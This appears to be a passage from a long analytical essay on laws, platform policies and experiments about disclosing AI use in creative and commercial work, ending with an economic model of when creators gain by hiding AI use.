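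The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion risks a fine of up to €300 million. For small and medium-sized businesses the cap is the lower of the two figures, and the 2026 regulation extended this to somewhat larger firms, called small mid-caps. A self-employed illustrator who takes in €40,000 a year and passes off a deepfake as a photograph would risk at most €1,200, and may worry more about her clients finding out.

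A large company also risks bad publicity. When the AI Office finds a breach, it must publish its decision and name the company, which would add an exposure penalty to the fine. The office has five years from the breach to act.

No fine under Article 50 had become public by early December 2026. It was too early to conclude much from this, because the labelling duties were four months old and the grace period for marking had ended only days before.

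Companies can show that they comply by following the voluntary code of practice, which independent experts drafted. The final version came out on 10 June 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026). On 18 November the European Commission (2026) listed 266 signatories. Of these, 103 had signed the part for providers and 219 the part for deployers, so 56 had signed both. The providers include OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Anthropic, but Midjourney has not signed. The deployers include Lufthansa, Bulgari and some Greek and Lithuanian news sites. No major film studio or book publisher has signed.

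The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have assessed the code as adequate. Authorities will mainly check whether signatories follow it, and may count that in their favour when setting a fine. Other companies have to explain their own methods and can expect more questions. But a signatory can still break the law, because the European Union gave such codes only limited legal effect, and following one does not create a presumption that a company complies with the Act.

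### California and China

California's AI Transparency Act also puts its main duties on providers. It applies to companies whose publicly available generators have more than a million monthly users, and it covers images, video and sound but not text. These companies must embed a hidden disclosure that identifies the provider, the system and the time of creation. They must also offer users a visible label and give the public a free tool for checking files. A 2025 amendment delayed the start from January to 2 August 2026. The state's attorney general and city and county lawyers can seek $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation.

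The novelist may decline the visible label, and the act doesn't require her to tell readers anything. Starting in January 2027, however, large online platforms must show users the provenance data in files. If she posts her pictures on such a platform with the hidden disclosure intact, her readers may learn that she used AI.

China's labelling measures, in force since 1 September 2025, assign duties to providers, users and platforms. The provider adds a hidden label to the file's metadata and, where the content might confuse the public, a visible or audible one. Anyone who posts AI-generated content must declare it. The platform then checks the file, so a post may be labelled even if the user declares nothing. It tells viewers that the content is AI-generated if it finds the hidden label, possibly AI-generated if it has only the user's declaration, and suspected to be AI-generated if it has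 neither but detects signs of AI.

A user can still ask the provider for a copy without the visible label. The provider may supply it after explaining that the duty to label passes to the user, and must keep a record of the request for at least six months. This lets people with a good reason, such as designers who will add their own notice, get a clean file, and the record provides evidence against users who never add one. The measures also forbid anyone to maliciously remove, alter or forge labels, or to supply tools for doing so.

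China's labeling rules set no fines of their own and refer to other laws for penalties. In practice, much of the punishment falls on accounts, which platforms can restrict or close. The Cyberspace Administration, China's internet regulator, reported in early 2026 that it had acted against thousands of accounts that spread misleading AI content without labels. Those accounts hid their use of AI, but they drew the regulator's attention because their material was false or misleading. An author who quietly used a chatbot for a novel is a less likely target.

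### Synthetic performers in New York

Since 9 June 2026, New York has required advertisers to disclose conspicuously when an advertisement contains a synthetic performer. *Digital Replicas, Synthetic Performers, and Advertising Law* (Protzmann, 2026) explains that a synthetic performer is an artificial human who isn't recognisable as any real person. A fake of a real actor is a digital replica and raises different legal questions. According to *Ads in New York must now label AI-generated 'synthetic performers'* (Huamani, 2026), the actors' union SAG-AFTRA was the law's biggest supporter, while advertising associations opposed it as vague and burdensome.

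The law exempts audio advertisements, advertisements that use AI only to translate speech, and advertisements for films, series and games that themselves feature synthetic performers. A clothing brand must therefore disclose that the fashion model in its advertisement is synthetic, while a studio may advertise a film with a synthetic lead without saying so.

According to McDermott's *New York's synthetic performer disclosure law*, the duty to disclose falls on whoever creates or produces the advertisement and has actual knowledge of the synthetic performer. This knowledge requirement protects a business that its agency has deceived, but it also gives a business a reason not to ask how its agency made a suspiciously cheap set of photographs, since it is legally safer not knowing.

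Under New York's synthetic performer disclosure law, the penalty is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for each later one. A single penalty may be less than a brand saves by not hiring a model and a photographer for a day. The statute doesn't define a single violation, so it's unclear how fast penalties add up. Croke Fairchild's *New York’s Synthetic Performer Disclosure Law is Now in Effect* points out that a violation could mean one advertisement, one placement or one day. Penalties for a campaign with 300 placements could range from $1,000 on the mildest reading to about $1.5 million on the harshest.

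Consumers can't sue under the law, but they can complain to the state attorney general. The attorney general's office told Bloomberg Law that it was already receiving complaints, according to Net Influencer. Scott's *AI Content Transparency Is Moving From Optional to Expected* reports four complaints within months, including one against the clothing brand Athletifreak and one against the eyewear maker Bloobloom. The complaint against Athletifreak began with screenshots. None of the four is known to have led to a penalty, and a complaint doesn't prove that the company broke the law.

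### Misleading silence and the FTC

No American federal law generally requires makers to disclose their use of AI. Noti-Victor looks to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to act against hidden AI authorship. The FTC can act against any kind of deceptive business practice. Under its 1983 policy, an omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and the missing fact would matter to their choice.

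Staying silent does not always meet that test. In *International Harvester*, a 1984 decision about tractors, the FTC distinguished half-truths from pure omissions. In a pure omission, the seller says nothing about a subject, and neither the product nor the sale creates a false impression. The FTC generally does not treat pure omissions as deceptive. If the novelist's publisher advertises "hand-painted illustrations", it makes a false claim. If it promotes the pictures with a photograph of her at an easel, it may have told a half-truth. If it only prints the pictures and sells the book, the FTC would have to argue that an illustrated novel by itself implies a human illustrator, which again depends on what readers expect.

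The law is clearer about people who vouch for a product. A 2024 FTC rule bans reviews and testimonials by people who don't exist, including people invented by AI. Scott recounts that the agency told Mashable a synthetic person who gives a testimonial or claims expertise "may be deceptive", with fines of up to $51,744 per violation. The FTC had already raised that maximum to $53,088 in January 2025. When no such rule covers a deception, the agency usually can't fine a first offence and has to begin with an order to stop.

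The FTC is not known to have punished an author, artist or studio for hiding AI use. Many of its AI cases instead concern companies that exaggerated what their AI could do. Its closest case to concealment was against Rytr, a writing service it accused in 2024 of helping customers produce fake reviews. It set aside the resulting order in December 2025.

### Platforms and the people they tell

YouTube requires uploaders to disclose realistic scenes that AI generated or substantially altered. They don't have to disclose AI-made cartoons, beauty filters or scripts written by a chatbot. The disclosure appears in the video's description, or more prominently if the video covers a topic such as health or elections. YouTube automatically labels videos made with some of its own AI tools, and it may label other videos whose uploaders didn't disclose AI use. If uploaders repeatedly fail to disclose,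 YouTube can remove the video or stop sharing advertising income with them. Automatic labels reduce the benefit of hiding AI use, but only for content that YouTube can recognise as AI-made.

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, likewise requires users to label realistic AI video and sound, and it labels pictures itself when it finds a provenance mark. In 2024 photographers complained that it had put "Made with AI" on real photographs they had only retouched. Meta changed the wording to "AI info" and later moved the label into a menu for content that AI had edited but not generated. This was fairer to the photographers, but it also made the label easier to miss on heavily edited pictures.

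Steam, the largest store for PC games, has developers describe their use of AI in a survey and publishes much of the answer on the game's page. Valve, which runs Steam, reviews the answers before release. In January 2026 it clarified that developers must disclose AI content that players see or hear, but not their use of tools that make development more efficient, such as coding assistants. A studio therefore has to tell prospective buyers if it generates its characters with AI, but not if AI writes most of its code. Developers also write the description themselves and have a reason to play down their use of AI.

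Amazon's self-publishing service, Kindle Direct Publishing, asks authors whether a book contains AI-generated text, images or translations, but it doesn't pass the answer on to readers. Authors can therefore answer truthfully without risking a reaction from readers. That should make honesty more common than it would be if Amazon showed readers the answer, though readers gain nothing from it. Amazon can remove a book that breaks its rules, but it would first have to find out that the author had lied.

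Amazon asks authors about AI-generated work but not AI-assisted work, and the distinction depends largely on who wrote the first draft. If a chatbot drafted a chapter, Amazon's guidelines class it as AI-generated even after the novelist has edited it substantially. An almost identical chapter would count as AI-assisted if she had written the first draft and the chatbot had thoroughly revised it. Only the author knows who wrote the first draft, so an author who wants to avoid disclosure can falsely claim to have written it.

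Even a private answer leaves a record. If the novelist tells Amazon that AI made her pictures but tells the Copyright Office that she made them herself, an alleged infringer could try to obtain the first statement in a lawsuit and use it against the second. Her safest course is to tell both the truth. Telling both the same lie is the next safest, but only until someone discovers it.

### Newspapers, music charts and journals

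Editors disagree about whether readers need to know that a writer used AI. The *Wall Street Journal* ran an opinion piece by the investor Stanley Druckenmiller without an AI notice, and its opinion editor defended this because the argument was Druckenmiller's own. The *Financial Times* published a prominent correction to a column by a Harvard professor who had not disclosed using AI, so contributors who stay silent there risk public embarrassment. Scott, who compares the cases, adds that *The New York Times* tells freelancers their work must be "the product of human creativity and craft". A freelancer who tells the paper that a chatbot wrote an article therefore risks losing the commission.

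Australia's music chart rules also give producers a reason to hide AI use. ARIA, the industry body that runs the charts, excluded wholly AI-generated tracks after an AI-vocal remix of Madonna's "Like a Prayer" had spent 16 weeks in the Top 20. AI-assisted tracks remain eligible if humans wrote the song and performed the lead vocal and main instruments. A producer who admits that AI sang the lead vocal therefore loses the chart place, while one who hides it can keep the place if ARIA doesn't detect the AI.

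Scientific journals mostly allow authors to use AI but expect them to disclose it. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose recommendations many medical journals follow, asks authors to describe their use of AI when they submit a paper and rules out naming an AI system as an author. Several large publishers don't require authors to disclose AI help with grammar and style. Editors depend heavily on authors' honesty, and many authors disclose nothing.

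Journals have punished undisclosed AI use. In 2023 *Physica Scripta* published a paper that contained the words "Regenerate response", the label of a button in ChatGPT. The authors confirmed that they had used ChatGPT to help draft the manuscript, and IOP Publishing decided to retract the paper because they had not declared this. Adding one sentence of disclosure at submission might well have prevented the retraction. More careful proofreading might also have prevented it, and an author who draws that lesson will hide AI use better next time.

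The cardiology journal *JACC* made the case in a 2026 editorial for not asking authors whether they used AI. There is a good argument for this policy where AI only helps with the writing. Authors are responsible for every sentence, whoever or whatever drafted it, and a note that a chatbot polished the prose doesn't help a cardiologist judge whether a drug works. If reviewers think less of papers with such a note, asking for one penalises only honest authors. Dropping the question removes that penalty, and authors who don't mention AI no longer break a rule.

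The argument is much weaker when AI did part of the research. If a model classified the heart scans or decided which patient records to exclude, other researchers can't repeat the study without knowing which model it was and how the authors used it. A journal could stop asking whether AI helped write the prose and still require that information in the methods section, where authors already have to name their statistical software. It would then have to decide whether authors must disclose a chatbot that drafted the discussion and, in doing so, suggested how to interpret the results.

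## What audiences and buyers do when AI use is admitted

A journal that stops asking about AI use spares honest authors a penalty only if readers think less of work when its author admits using AI. Researchers can test this by giving everyone the same text or tune and changing only the label that says who made it. The labels are assigned at random, so a consistent gap in the ratings must come from the label.

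### The same story with a different author

In *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, Raj, Berg and Seamans (2026) report 16 such experiments on creative writing, with 27,491 participants in total. They registered their plans before collecting the data. In most of the experiments, people read a poem or a short piece of fiction by ChatGPT. Some were told that AI had written it, and others that a person had, usually described as "a participant in a prior study". The early experiments asked for ratings of quality, creativity and enjoyment, and most of the later ones asked how appealing the piece was.

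Readers who believed that AI was involved gave ratings 6.2 per cent lower on average, according to the University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware*. At that rate, a story that would have scored 5 out of 7 would score about 4.7. But in one experiment, with 2,755 readers, the AI label reduced enjoyment and had no clear effect on ratings of quality or creativity. *Art-ificial Intelligence*, a 2023 paper by the same researchers that Raj withdrew the following year, reported no meaningful effect for short stories and a penalty only for emotional poems.

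Their final experiment is the most telling because it used stories presumably written without AI. Readers saw one of five stories that had won a *Writer's Digest* competition between 2018 and 2022. Compared with readers told that a person had written the story, those told that an AI model had written it rated its appeal 0.393 points lower, and those told that a person had written it using an AI model rated it 0.390 points lower. Clumsy machine prose presumably can't explain the lower ratings. Readers also gave essentially no credit for human involvement, which suggests that a novelist who wrote her own chapters and had a chatbot polish them could be marked down as much as if the chatbot had written them. But "using an AI model" leaves open how much the model did, and readers may have assumed that it did most of the writing.

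The researchers tried several ways to shrink the penalty. They used stories about animals, aliens and robots, asked readers to judge objective quality instead of artistry, and had some read an article about AI's emotional abilities beforehand. They also gave the AI a name, a gender and a picture. Alien characters softened the penalty in one experiment and a humanised AI made it worse in another, but neither result held up when the team ran a similar experiment again. With this many attempts, a few will seem to have an effect by chance.

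Perceived authenticity seems to explain much of the penalty. Readers who believed that AI had written a piece found it less authentic, and once the researchers adjusted for this, they could no longer detect a clear penalty. The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the penalty itself, because the researchers assigned the labels at random but only measured authenticity. Readers who disliked a story for some other reason might also have called it inauthentic.

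These numbers may also overstate how much an author loses by disclosing AI use rather than keeping quiet. Raj and colleagues mostly compared an AI label with a human one, but an author who keeps quiet uses neither. If readers already half suspect that an unlabelled book is machine-made, they will judge it less favourably than one labelled as human-made, so disclosure will hurt the author less than the experiments suggest.

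### Reputation, denial and exposure

Disclosing AI use can damage even a famous artist's reputation. *Artists and writers are often hesitant to disclose they've collaborated with AI* (Carnevale, 2026) describes an experiment in which Joel Carnevale, who studies management at Florida International University, and two colleagues played people a short composition, supposedly from a video game soundtrack. Some participants believed that the film composer Hans Zimmer had written it, and others that a first-year music student had. Both lost standing when participants heard that the composer had worked with AI. Zimmer's name helped in one respect, since participants assumed that he had relied on the AI less than the student had.

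FIU's *AI may boost productivity* (2026) notes that Zimmer has said he would not use AI to compose, so anyone who knew this could have rated him lower for breaking his word. A famous composer who had made no such statement might be rated higher.

Carnevale's second experiment concerned an advertising employee well known for creativity. Depending on the version, the employee admitted using AI for creative work, admitted using it only for tasks such as scheduling meetings, rejected it because creativity should come from one's own thoughts, or didn't mention it. Admitting creative use hurt the employee's reputation, and admitting only administrative use still did some damage. Rejecting AI didn't help the employee's reputation any more than not mentioning it. A false denial would therefore have gained the employee nothing, and someone could have discovered the lie. But nobody in the scenario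 had accused the employee of anything, and a denial may help more when someone is already under suspicion.

It isn't settled whether audiences punish the work or the person. *Creative Collaboration With Artificial Intelligence Negatively Impacts Creator Reputation* (McGuire) found no reliable difference between ratings of work by a human and an AI and ratings of work by two humans. The people who had worked with AI were still judged less favorably, partly because others thought they had made less effort. Such a penalty would matter much more to a writer who needs a publisher's next contract than to one who publishes each book under a new pen name.

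Disclosing AI use also lowers trust, and not only in the arts. *The transparency dilemma*, by Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona, reports 13 experiments in which people trusted those who disclosed AI use less than those who did not. According to Ober (2025), in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, students' trust in these experiments fell by 16 per cent when a professor had used AI for grading, and clients' trust in graphic designers fell by 20 per cent. Trust still fell when people were told that AI had only proofread the work or that a human had checked it.

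Schilke and Reimann argue that people lose trust because they expect human effort in certain tasks and see AI as an illegitimate way of doing them. Trust fell whether disclosure was voluntary or mandatory, so viewers may not excuse a studio's deepfakes just because European law required the studio to label them.

Trust fell further when a third party revealed the AI use than when people disclosed it themselves. The University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (2025) concludes that being upfront may ultimately be the better policy. That is sound advice for people who expect to be caught, but for everyone else it depends on how likely exposure is, since only those exposed by others suffer the larger loss of trust.

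Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026) report a severe case from the book trade in *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*. The publisher Hachette dropped the horror novel *Shy Girl* in 2026 after outside analysts concluded that AI had produced most of the text. A publisher can end a book's prospects while readers are still making up their minds.

Suspicion among readers can do much less damage. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (Dibia, 2026) examined 863 reviews of one to three stars for 78 Amazon bestsellers and found that 4.4 per cent expressed suspicion of AI authorship. For books about generative AI, the share was 35.1 per cent (13 of 37 reviews). Half of the critical reviews of one book cited AI authorship, yet the book kept an average of 4.1 stars. Some reviewers had concrete grounds, such as an author who didn't seem to exist. Others used "AI-generated" as an insult for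 shallow writing, so an author who never used a chatbot can suffer part of the exposure penalty.

### Lower ratings, same money

Participants can rate a story highly without giving anything up, so Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, asked 654 Americans what they would give up to finish one. All read the opening of the same story, which GPT-4 had written in the style of the author Jason Brown. Half believed it was Brown's own work, and half knew ChatGPT had written it. The story stopped midway, and readers were asked how much of a fifty-cent bonus they would give up to see the ending, and how many minutes of typing they would do for it. A random draw then set the required amount, and only those who had offered at least that much could read on, so nobody gained by misstating what they would give up.

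The readers who knew about the AI rated the story 0.28 standard deviations lower, a modest gap relative to the variation among readers. But the two groups' offers of money and time differed by only 0.2 cents and 0.04 minutes, and they spent about the same time reading. Over a third of participants said they would pay more for human writing. Among them, those who saw the AI label rated the story half a standard deviation lower than those who didn't, but offered as much money.

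The experiment can't quite show that the penalty affects only what readers say and not what they will pay. Readers whose ratings were one standard deviation higher offered 4.8 cents more, so a drop of 0.28 standard deviations would predict a loss of about 1.3 cents, against an average offer of around 18 cents. With 654 people and a margin of error of about two cents either way, the experiment could easily have missed a loss of that size. It does rule out a collapse in what people would pay. Raj and colleagues got a similar result when they offered 864 readers another sample if they gave up a ten-cent bonus. The AI label made no significant difference to who accepted.

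Both tests also came after people had begun to read, when curiosity about the ending might lead them to pay no matter who wrote it. The novelist's customers decide earlier, while looking at the cover and description, with thousands of other books a click away. A label could put them off before they start reading.

In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025) showed 3,861 British adults a news article about universal basic income, a proposal for regular payments to everybody. About half saw a line at the end attributing the article to ChatGPT. The line lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.163 points on a five-point scale and reduced interest in the subject. It had no significant effect on support for the policy or on worry about misinformation in general.

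This study has an advantage over most of the others because its participants came from a random sample of British addresses rather than a pool of volunteers. The label did less harm among people who had first read a short explanation of generative AI and its use in news, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. Familiarity might therefore reduce the penalty, but Schilke and Reimann found a loss of trust even among people who used AI often.

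### When nobody knows who wrote it

Blind comparisons, in which judges don't know the author, suggest that people often don't dislike what AI produces, which makes the penalty harder to explain. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) recruited 28 writers, nearly all from graduate creative writing programmes, to imitate passages by well-known authors such as Marilynne Robinson. They gave three AI models the same instructions and examples. The writers and 131 people without such training then judged pairs of excerpts, and no writer judged their own work.

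The expert judges preferred the human version in 82.7 per cent of pairs. The lay judges chose it in 44 per cent, which is close enough to half that they may have had no preference. The researchers then trained one model further on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. After this training, experts favoured the AI excerpt in 62 per cent of pairs and lay judges in 69 per cent. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) describes a related test with 516 college-educated readers, who preferred the quality of AI prose even when the model had no extra training.

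The experiments used passages of at most 450 words in a borrowed style, so they can't show whether readers would enjoy a whole AI-written novel. The models date from 2024, and current ones are far more capable. Still, the results suggest that an AI label can put people off writing they might otherwise have liked.

The writers' reactions fit the findings on authenticity. Chakrabarty and Dhillon later interviewed 21 of them and revealed which excerpts had come from AI. One was "pretty horrified" to have missed the AI writing. Several began to see the value of writing in the effort and intention behind it, which readers can't see on the page and have to take on trust.

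The evidence on music is more mixed. ProMarket's *Consumers prefer AI music until they're told it's AI* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which disclosing AI did not lower ratings of electronic dance music, with or without vocals, perhaps because listeners expect machines in that genre. According to the University of Dayton's *Listeners say they hate AI music* (2026), 88 per cent of consumers say they prefer human-made music, but the preference disappears within a minute of listening. People who enjoyed an AI song were still 15 to 25 per cent less willing to endorse it. That reluctance could hurt a musician who depends on fans to share songs more than a poor rating would.

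### Clicks, sales and game reviews

A 6 per cent lower rating could reduce income by much less or much more than 6 per cent. Suppose a thousand people are considering the novelist's book and the label makes each of them like it slightly less. She may lose three sales if nearly all of them were keen, or three hundred if most were undecided. An online study that pays people to read one story can't distinguish these cases, and it leaves out the editors, shops and chart compilers who can reject a work before the public sees it. Such a study can show that the label changes people's opinions, but measuring the lost income requires market data.

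The Decoder's *Telling consumers an ad is AI-generated cuts clicks by 31 percent* reports a field study on Google's display network in which advertisements made entirely by AI drew 19 per cent more clicks than human-made ones. Disclosing the use of AI cut clicks by 31 per cent. If both figures held for the same campaign, an advertisement that would get 100 clicks if made by humans would get 119 if made by AI without a label and about 82 with one. The advertiser would therefore get the most clicks by using AI without disclosing it, and would get more from a human-made advertisement than from a labelled AI one.

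ContentGrip's *AI disclosure labels show no downside in ad metrics, MediaScience study finds* reports contrary evidence from a test of 900 Americans, in which several kinds of label on video advertisements did no measurable harm. MediaScience ran the test together with its own AI video platform, so it had an interest in the result. Advertisers have interests too, and their trade body, the IAB, cites the loss of clicks as a reason to limit disclosure to cases where AI could mislead people, according to MediaPost's *IAB AI labeling cuts clickthroughs by a third*.

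Steam publishes developers' answers about AI use alongside the number of player reviews, which gives an indication of demand. The analysis firm Game Oracle compared nearly 10,000 games from January to October 2025, about 21 per cent of which disclosed AI use. Digital Citizen's *Steam Games That Disclose AI Use May Sell Far Less* reports that those games averaged four reviews in their first month, compared with seven for the others. A gap remained after the analysts allowed for genre, release date, the developer's experience and publisher support. PC Gamer's *Data analyst finds AI stigma on Steam* puts the reduction at around 53 per cent. The reduction was largest for accomplished developers, while AI made no difference to low-quality games.

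That effect is far bigger than any of the ratings experiments would suggest, and some of it probably isn't a reaction to the disclosure. A studio that generates its artwork may also have less money for testing and marketing, which the controls can't fully capture. Reviews are only a rough guide to sales, and the comparison group includes games whose developers used AI without admitting it. Still, the pattern among strong developers agrees with Carnevale's finding that a good reputation doesn't protect its owner.

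Chakrabarty and colleagues ran a detector over the full text of 14,419 self-published novels on Amazon, none of which disclosed whether AI had helped write them, and matched the results to daily sales. Books in which the detector attributed over a quarter of the text to AI made up 20 per cent of titles but 12.1 per cent of early sales. Per title, they sold about half as well as books with no detected AI text. A disclosure penalty can't explain the gap, since none of the books disclosed AI use, but they may have been less well written or their authors may have lacked a following. Even so, the share of sales going to these AI-heavy books rose from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20 per cent by the second quarter of 2026, and the most successful one took in $643,000 before Amazon's commission.

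There is little evidence that people will pay more for something because AI made it. Only 1.5 per cent of Abel and Johnson's participants said they would have offered more for an AI story. The strongest evidence comes from online shopping. *Generative AI and Firm Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports that adding AI to seven customer-facing services at a large online retailer raised sales by between 0 and 16.3 per cent, depending on how much AI improved on the existing service. The customers were buying ordinary goods, so this is better evidence that improved service raises sales than that an AI label attracts buyers. Some software companies evidently do expect the label to attract customers, since the FTC has pursued companies for exaggerating what their AI could do. People who buy a translation program mostly care whether it translates well, while many people who buy a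 novel also care who wrote it.

### Does silence wrong the audience?

Noti-Victor makes that concern central to his argument in *Regulating Hidden AI Authorship* that hidden AI authorship harms consumers. He starts from what legal scholars call process preferences, which are preferences about how something was made. A shopper may want eggs from free-roaming hens even if she can't taste the difference. Similarly, a reader may object to AI because it takes work from illustrators, or because she values a picture more if a person drew it. A fan may want songs from a particular singer and not from a machine that copies the voice. Consumers can't act on these preferences if they aren't told how a work was made.

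Noti-Victor accepts that the law needn't protect every preference, so he adds an argument about what art is for. People use novels and songs to understand themselves and imagine other lives, and he thinks this depends on a human having made the work. If audiences can't tell whether a human did, he argues, they have to treat every work as mere entertainment, including those made by humans. He doesn't regard AI art as immoral, but he wants people to know when art is made by AI so they can choose how to approach it.

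Sarah Wu and Kevin Holmes's findings both support and complicate Noti-Victor's position. They asked listeners to imagine stories while music played. Pieces labeled "Composer: AI" prompted fewer and duller stories, even when a human had composed them, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Listeners engage less deeply with music labeled as AI*. Belief in a human composer evidently enriches the experience, so telling listeners that a piece was made by AI would take away some of their pleasure. Noti-Victor can reply that listeners don't want a pleasure that rests on a mistake. Wu and Holmes also see harm to the human creators whose work went into the AI and who get neither credit nor payment.

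Abel and Johnson's results raise a different difficulty. A vegetarian can complain if a restaurant hides the meat stock in her soup, even if she enjoyed it, because she would have refused it had she known. The readers who said they valued human writing knew about the AI use, and on average they offered just as much for the ending. Hiding it would have kept information from them but hardly changed what they did. These are averages, though, so a minority may have refused the ending, and those readers would have the same complaint as the vegetarian if the AI use were hidden.

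Ghostwriting doesn't weaken Noti-Victor's argument about art, since a human still wrote what the reader is reading, but it is a harder case for his argument about fans. Someone who buys a singer's memoir wants to hear from the singer, and a ghostwriter's prose fails to provide that just as a machine's does. If the singer dictated forty hours of memories and a chatbot put them in order, the book might contain more of her than one ghostwritten from two short interviews.

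Opponents of a duty to disclose can also point out that the law has never made artists explain their process. Painters have let assistants fill in backgrounds, and editors have rewritten whole chapters without a credit. A general duty to describe all this would be unworkable, but Noti-Victor would require much less, namely disclosure when AI does more than assist. The readers in the last experiment by Raj and colleagues didn't make that distinction, and penalised AI-assisted humans as heavily as AI alone. A rule meant to serve their preferences would therefore have to cover the novelist's polished chapters. She still wrote those chapters, so a rule meant to protect the connection between reader and writer could exempt them and apply only to her pictures.

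## When hiding AI use pays: a worked model

If readers mark a book down when its author admits using AI, a classic result in economics implies that she shouldn't be able to avoid the penalty for long by saying nothing. Paul Milgrom, in *Good News and Bad News* (1981), and Sanford Grossman, independently, showed that buyers assume the worst about whatever a seller withholds, which pushes sellers to disclose.

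Suppose five novels are 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% machine-written, and readers who knew this would pay $10, $8, $6, $4 and $2 for them. If no author discloses, readers can't tell the books apart and pay the average, $6. The $10 and $8 novelists do better by proving how they wrote their books. The other three novels are now worth $4 on average, so the $6 novelist discloses too. That leaves an average of $3, so the $4 novelist also discloses, and readers can infer that the remaining book is the entirely machine-written one. Economists call this process unravelling. When it is complete, hiding AI use gains nothing, because readers pay $2 for the last novel whether or not its author discloses.

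### Why silence survives

Unravelling happens only if sellers can prove what they disclose and can do so at little cost. Buyers must also know that the seller has the information, notice when she withholds it, and agree on what counts as good news. Several of these conditions don't hold for AI use.

Unravelling fails worst over proof, because it has to start with the author who used no AI, and she has almost no way to prove it. Anybody can print "written by a human" on a cover. McGurk and Khachaturov (2026), in *Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets*, say that a human-made label works when the extra money buyers pay for it is more than the label costs a human maker and less than it costs an AI user to obtain it falsely. Suppose the label adds $3 to the price and an honest author pays $1 to have someone inspect her drafts. If forging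 convincing drafts costs $5, only honest authors will buy the label. If a chatbot can forge them for 50 cents, everybody will buy it and readers will learn nothing from it.

*Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) proves that full disclosure remains possible even when disclosing is costly, as long as the cost never exceeds what the disclosed item is worth, because buyers can assume that an item is worthless if its seller doesn't disclose. But outcomes in which only some sellers disclose may also be possible. An author who would lose valuable rights by admitting AI use may also face a cost greater than the work is worth.

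Authors don't always have the information either. Cooper's musicians no longer remember which tracks contain generated sounds, so they have nothing definite to withhold. Audiences also disagree about whether AI use is good or bad news. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) connects silence with this kind of uncertainty, and cites studies in which the top business schools were the least likely to disclose their rankings and the highest-rated restaurants didn't disclose their hygiene ratings. A famous novelist who never mentions AI may likewise be relying on her reputation.

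Unravelling often stops partway even for ordinary goods. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (2026) gives the example of nutrition labels, which makers of healthy food tend to adopt voluntarily but makers of unhealthy food often don't.

### A creator's three choices

In *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?*, Wu, Zhang and Mehra (2026) go to the other extreme and assume that viewers infer nothing from a missing label. They model a platform, such as YouTube, that shares its revenue with creators and requires them to label AI content.

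Human work has quality 1 and costs the creator c to make. AI work has quality v and costs her δc, where δ is between 0 and 1. Revenue is proportional to quality as viewers perceive it, and the platform keeps a share r of revenue as commission. If she labels the AI work, viewers value it at a fraction f of its quality. This fraction is close to 1 in fields where viewers hardly care who made the work, and close to 0 where they badly want a human to have made it.

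If she doesn't label it, the platform's detector catches her with probability β. Viewers then apply the discount f and a further trust discount k, because she concealed something, and the platform imposes a penalty p. If the detector misses the work, viewers value it at its full quality. Her three possible payoffs are:

- human work: 1 − r − c
- disclosed AI: (1 − r)fv − δc
- hidden AI: (1 − r)[β(fkv − p) + (1 − β)v] − δc

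The disclosure penalty enters through f, and the exposure penalty adds k and p to it.

Wu and colleagues use r = 0.3, c = 0.5, β = 0.6 and k = 0.8 in their charts. This example also assumes that AI halves the cost of production (δ = 0.5) and produces work a fifth better than the creator's own (v = 1.2). These values illustrate the mechanism and aren't estimates for any real platform.

If a creator's viewers halve the value of labelled work (f = 0.5), she earns 1 − 0.3 − 0.5 = 0.20 by working by hand and 0.7 × 0.5 × 1.2 − 0.25 = 0.17 by using AI and disclosing it. If she hides the AI use and there is no penalty, her work is worth 0.48 when the detector catches it and 1.2 when it doesn't, or 0.768 on average. She keeps 70 per cent of that and pays 0.25 in costs, which leaves her with 0.29, well above the other two options.

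A penalty of 0.3 cuts her payoff from hiding AI use to 0.16. The penalty is meant to make her disclose, but she stops using AI instead, because her payoff is 0.20 from working by hand and only 0.17 from disclosed AI use.

The model spreads creators evenly over values of f from 0 to 1. Those with the lowest values work by hand, those in the middle use AI and hide it, and those with the highest use AI and disclose it.

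| Penalty p | Work by hand | Hide AI use | Disclose AI use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28% | 49% | 23% |
| 0.2 | 49% | 9% | 42% |
| 0.3 | 54% | 0% | 46% |

No creators hide their AI use once the penalty reaches about 0.24. Of those who hid it when there was no penalty, roughly half go back to working by hand and half disclose.

The 23 per cent who disclose without any threat have an f above 0.77, so the label costs them less than the risk of the extra trust discount. If revenue followed ratings, the 6 per cent drop that Raj and colleagues measured for creative writing would put f at about 0.94, well inside this group. The gap in reviews between Steam games would put it near 0.5. Whether hiding pays in a given market therefore depends heavily on f, which researchers have measured only roughly.

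### Adding a legal loss

The model leaves out copyright law. As an extension that is not in Wu and colleagues' paper, suppose the creator loses a further amount L whenever her AI use becomes known, for instance because she can no longer charge others for using her pictures. She loses L for certain if she discloses, but only βL on average if she hides, because the detector catches her with probability β. The gain from hiding rather than disclosing therefore rises by (1 − β)L.

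With L = 0.1 and no platform penalty, the creator at f = 0.5 earns 0.07 from disclosed AI and 0.23 from hidden AI, so the gap widens from 0.12 to 0.16. Across all creators, 43 per cent now work by hand, 43 per cent hide their AI use and 14 per cent disclose it. Fewer creators hide than before because some have stopped using AI, but the share of AI users who hide rises from about two thirds to three quarters.

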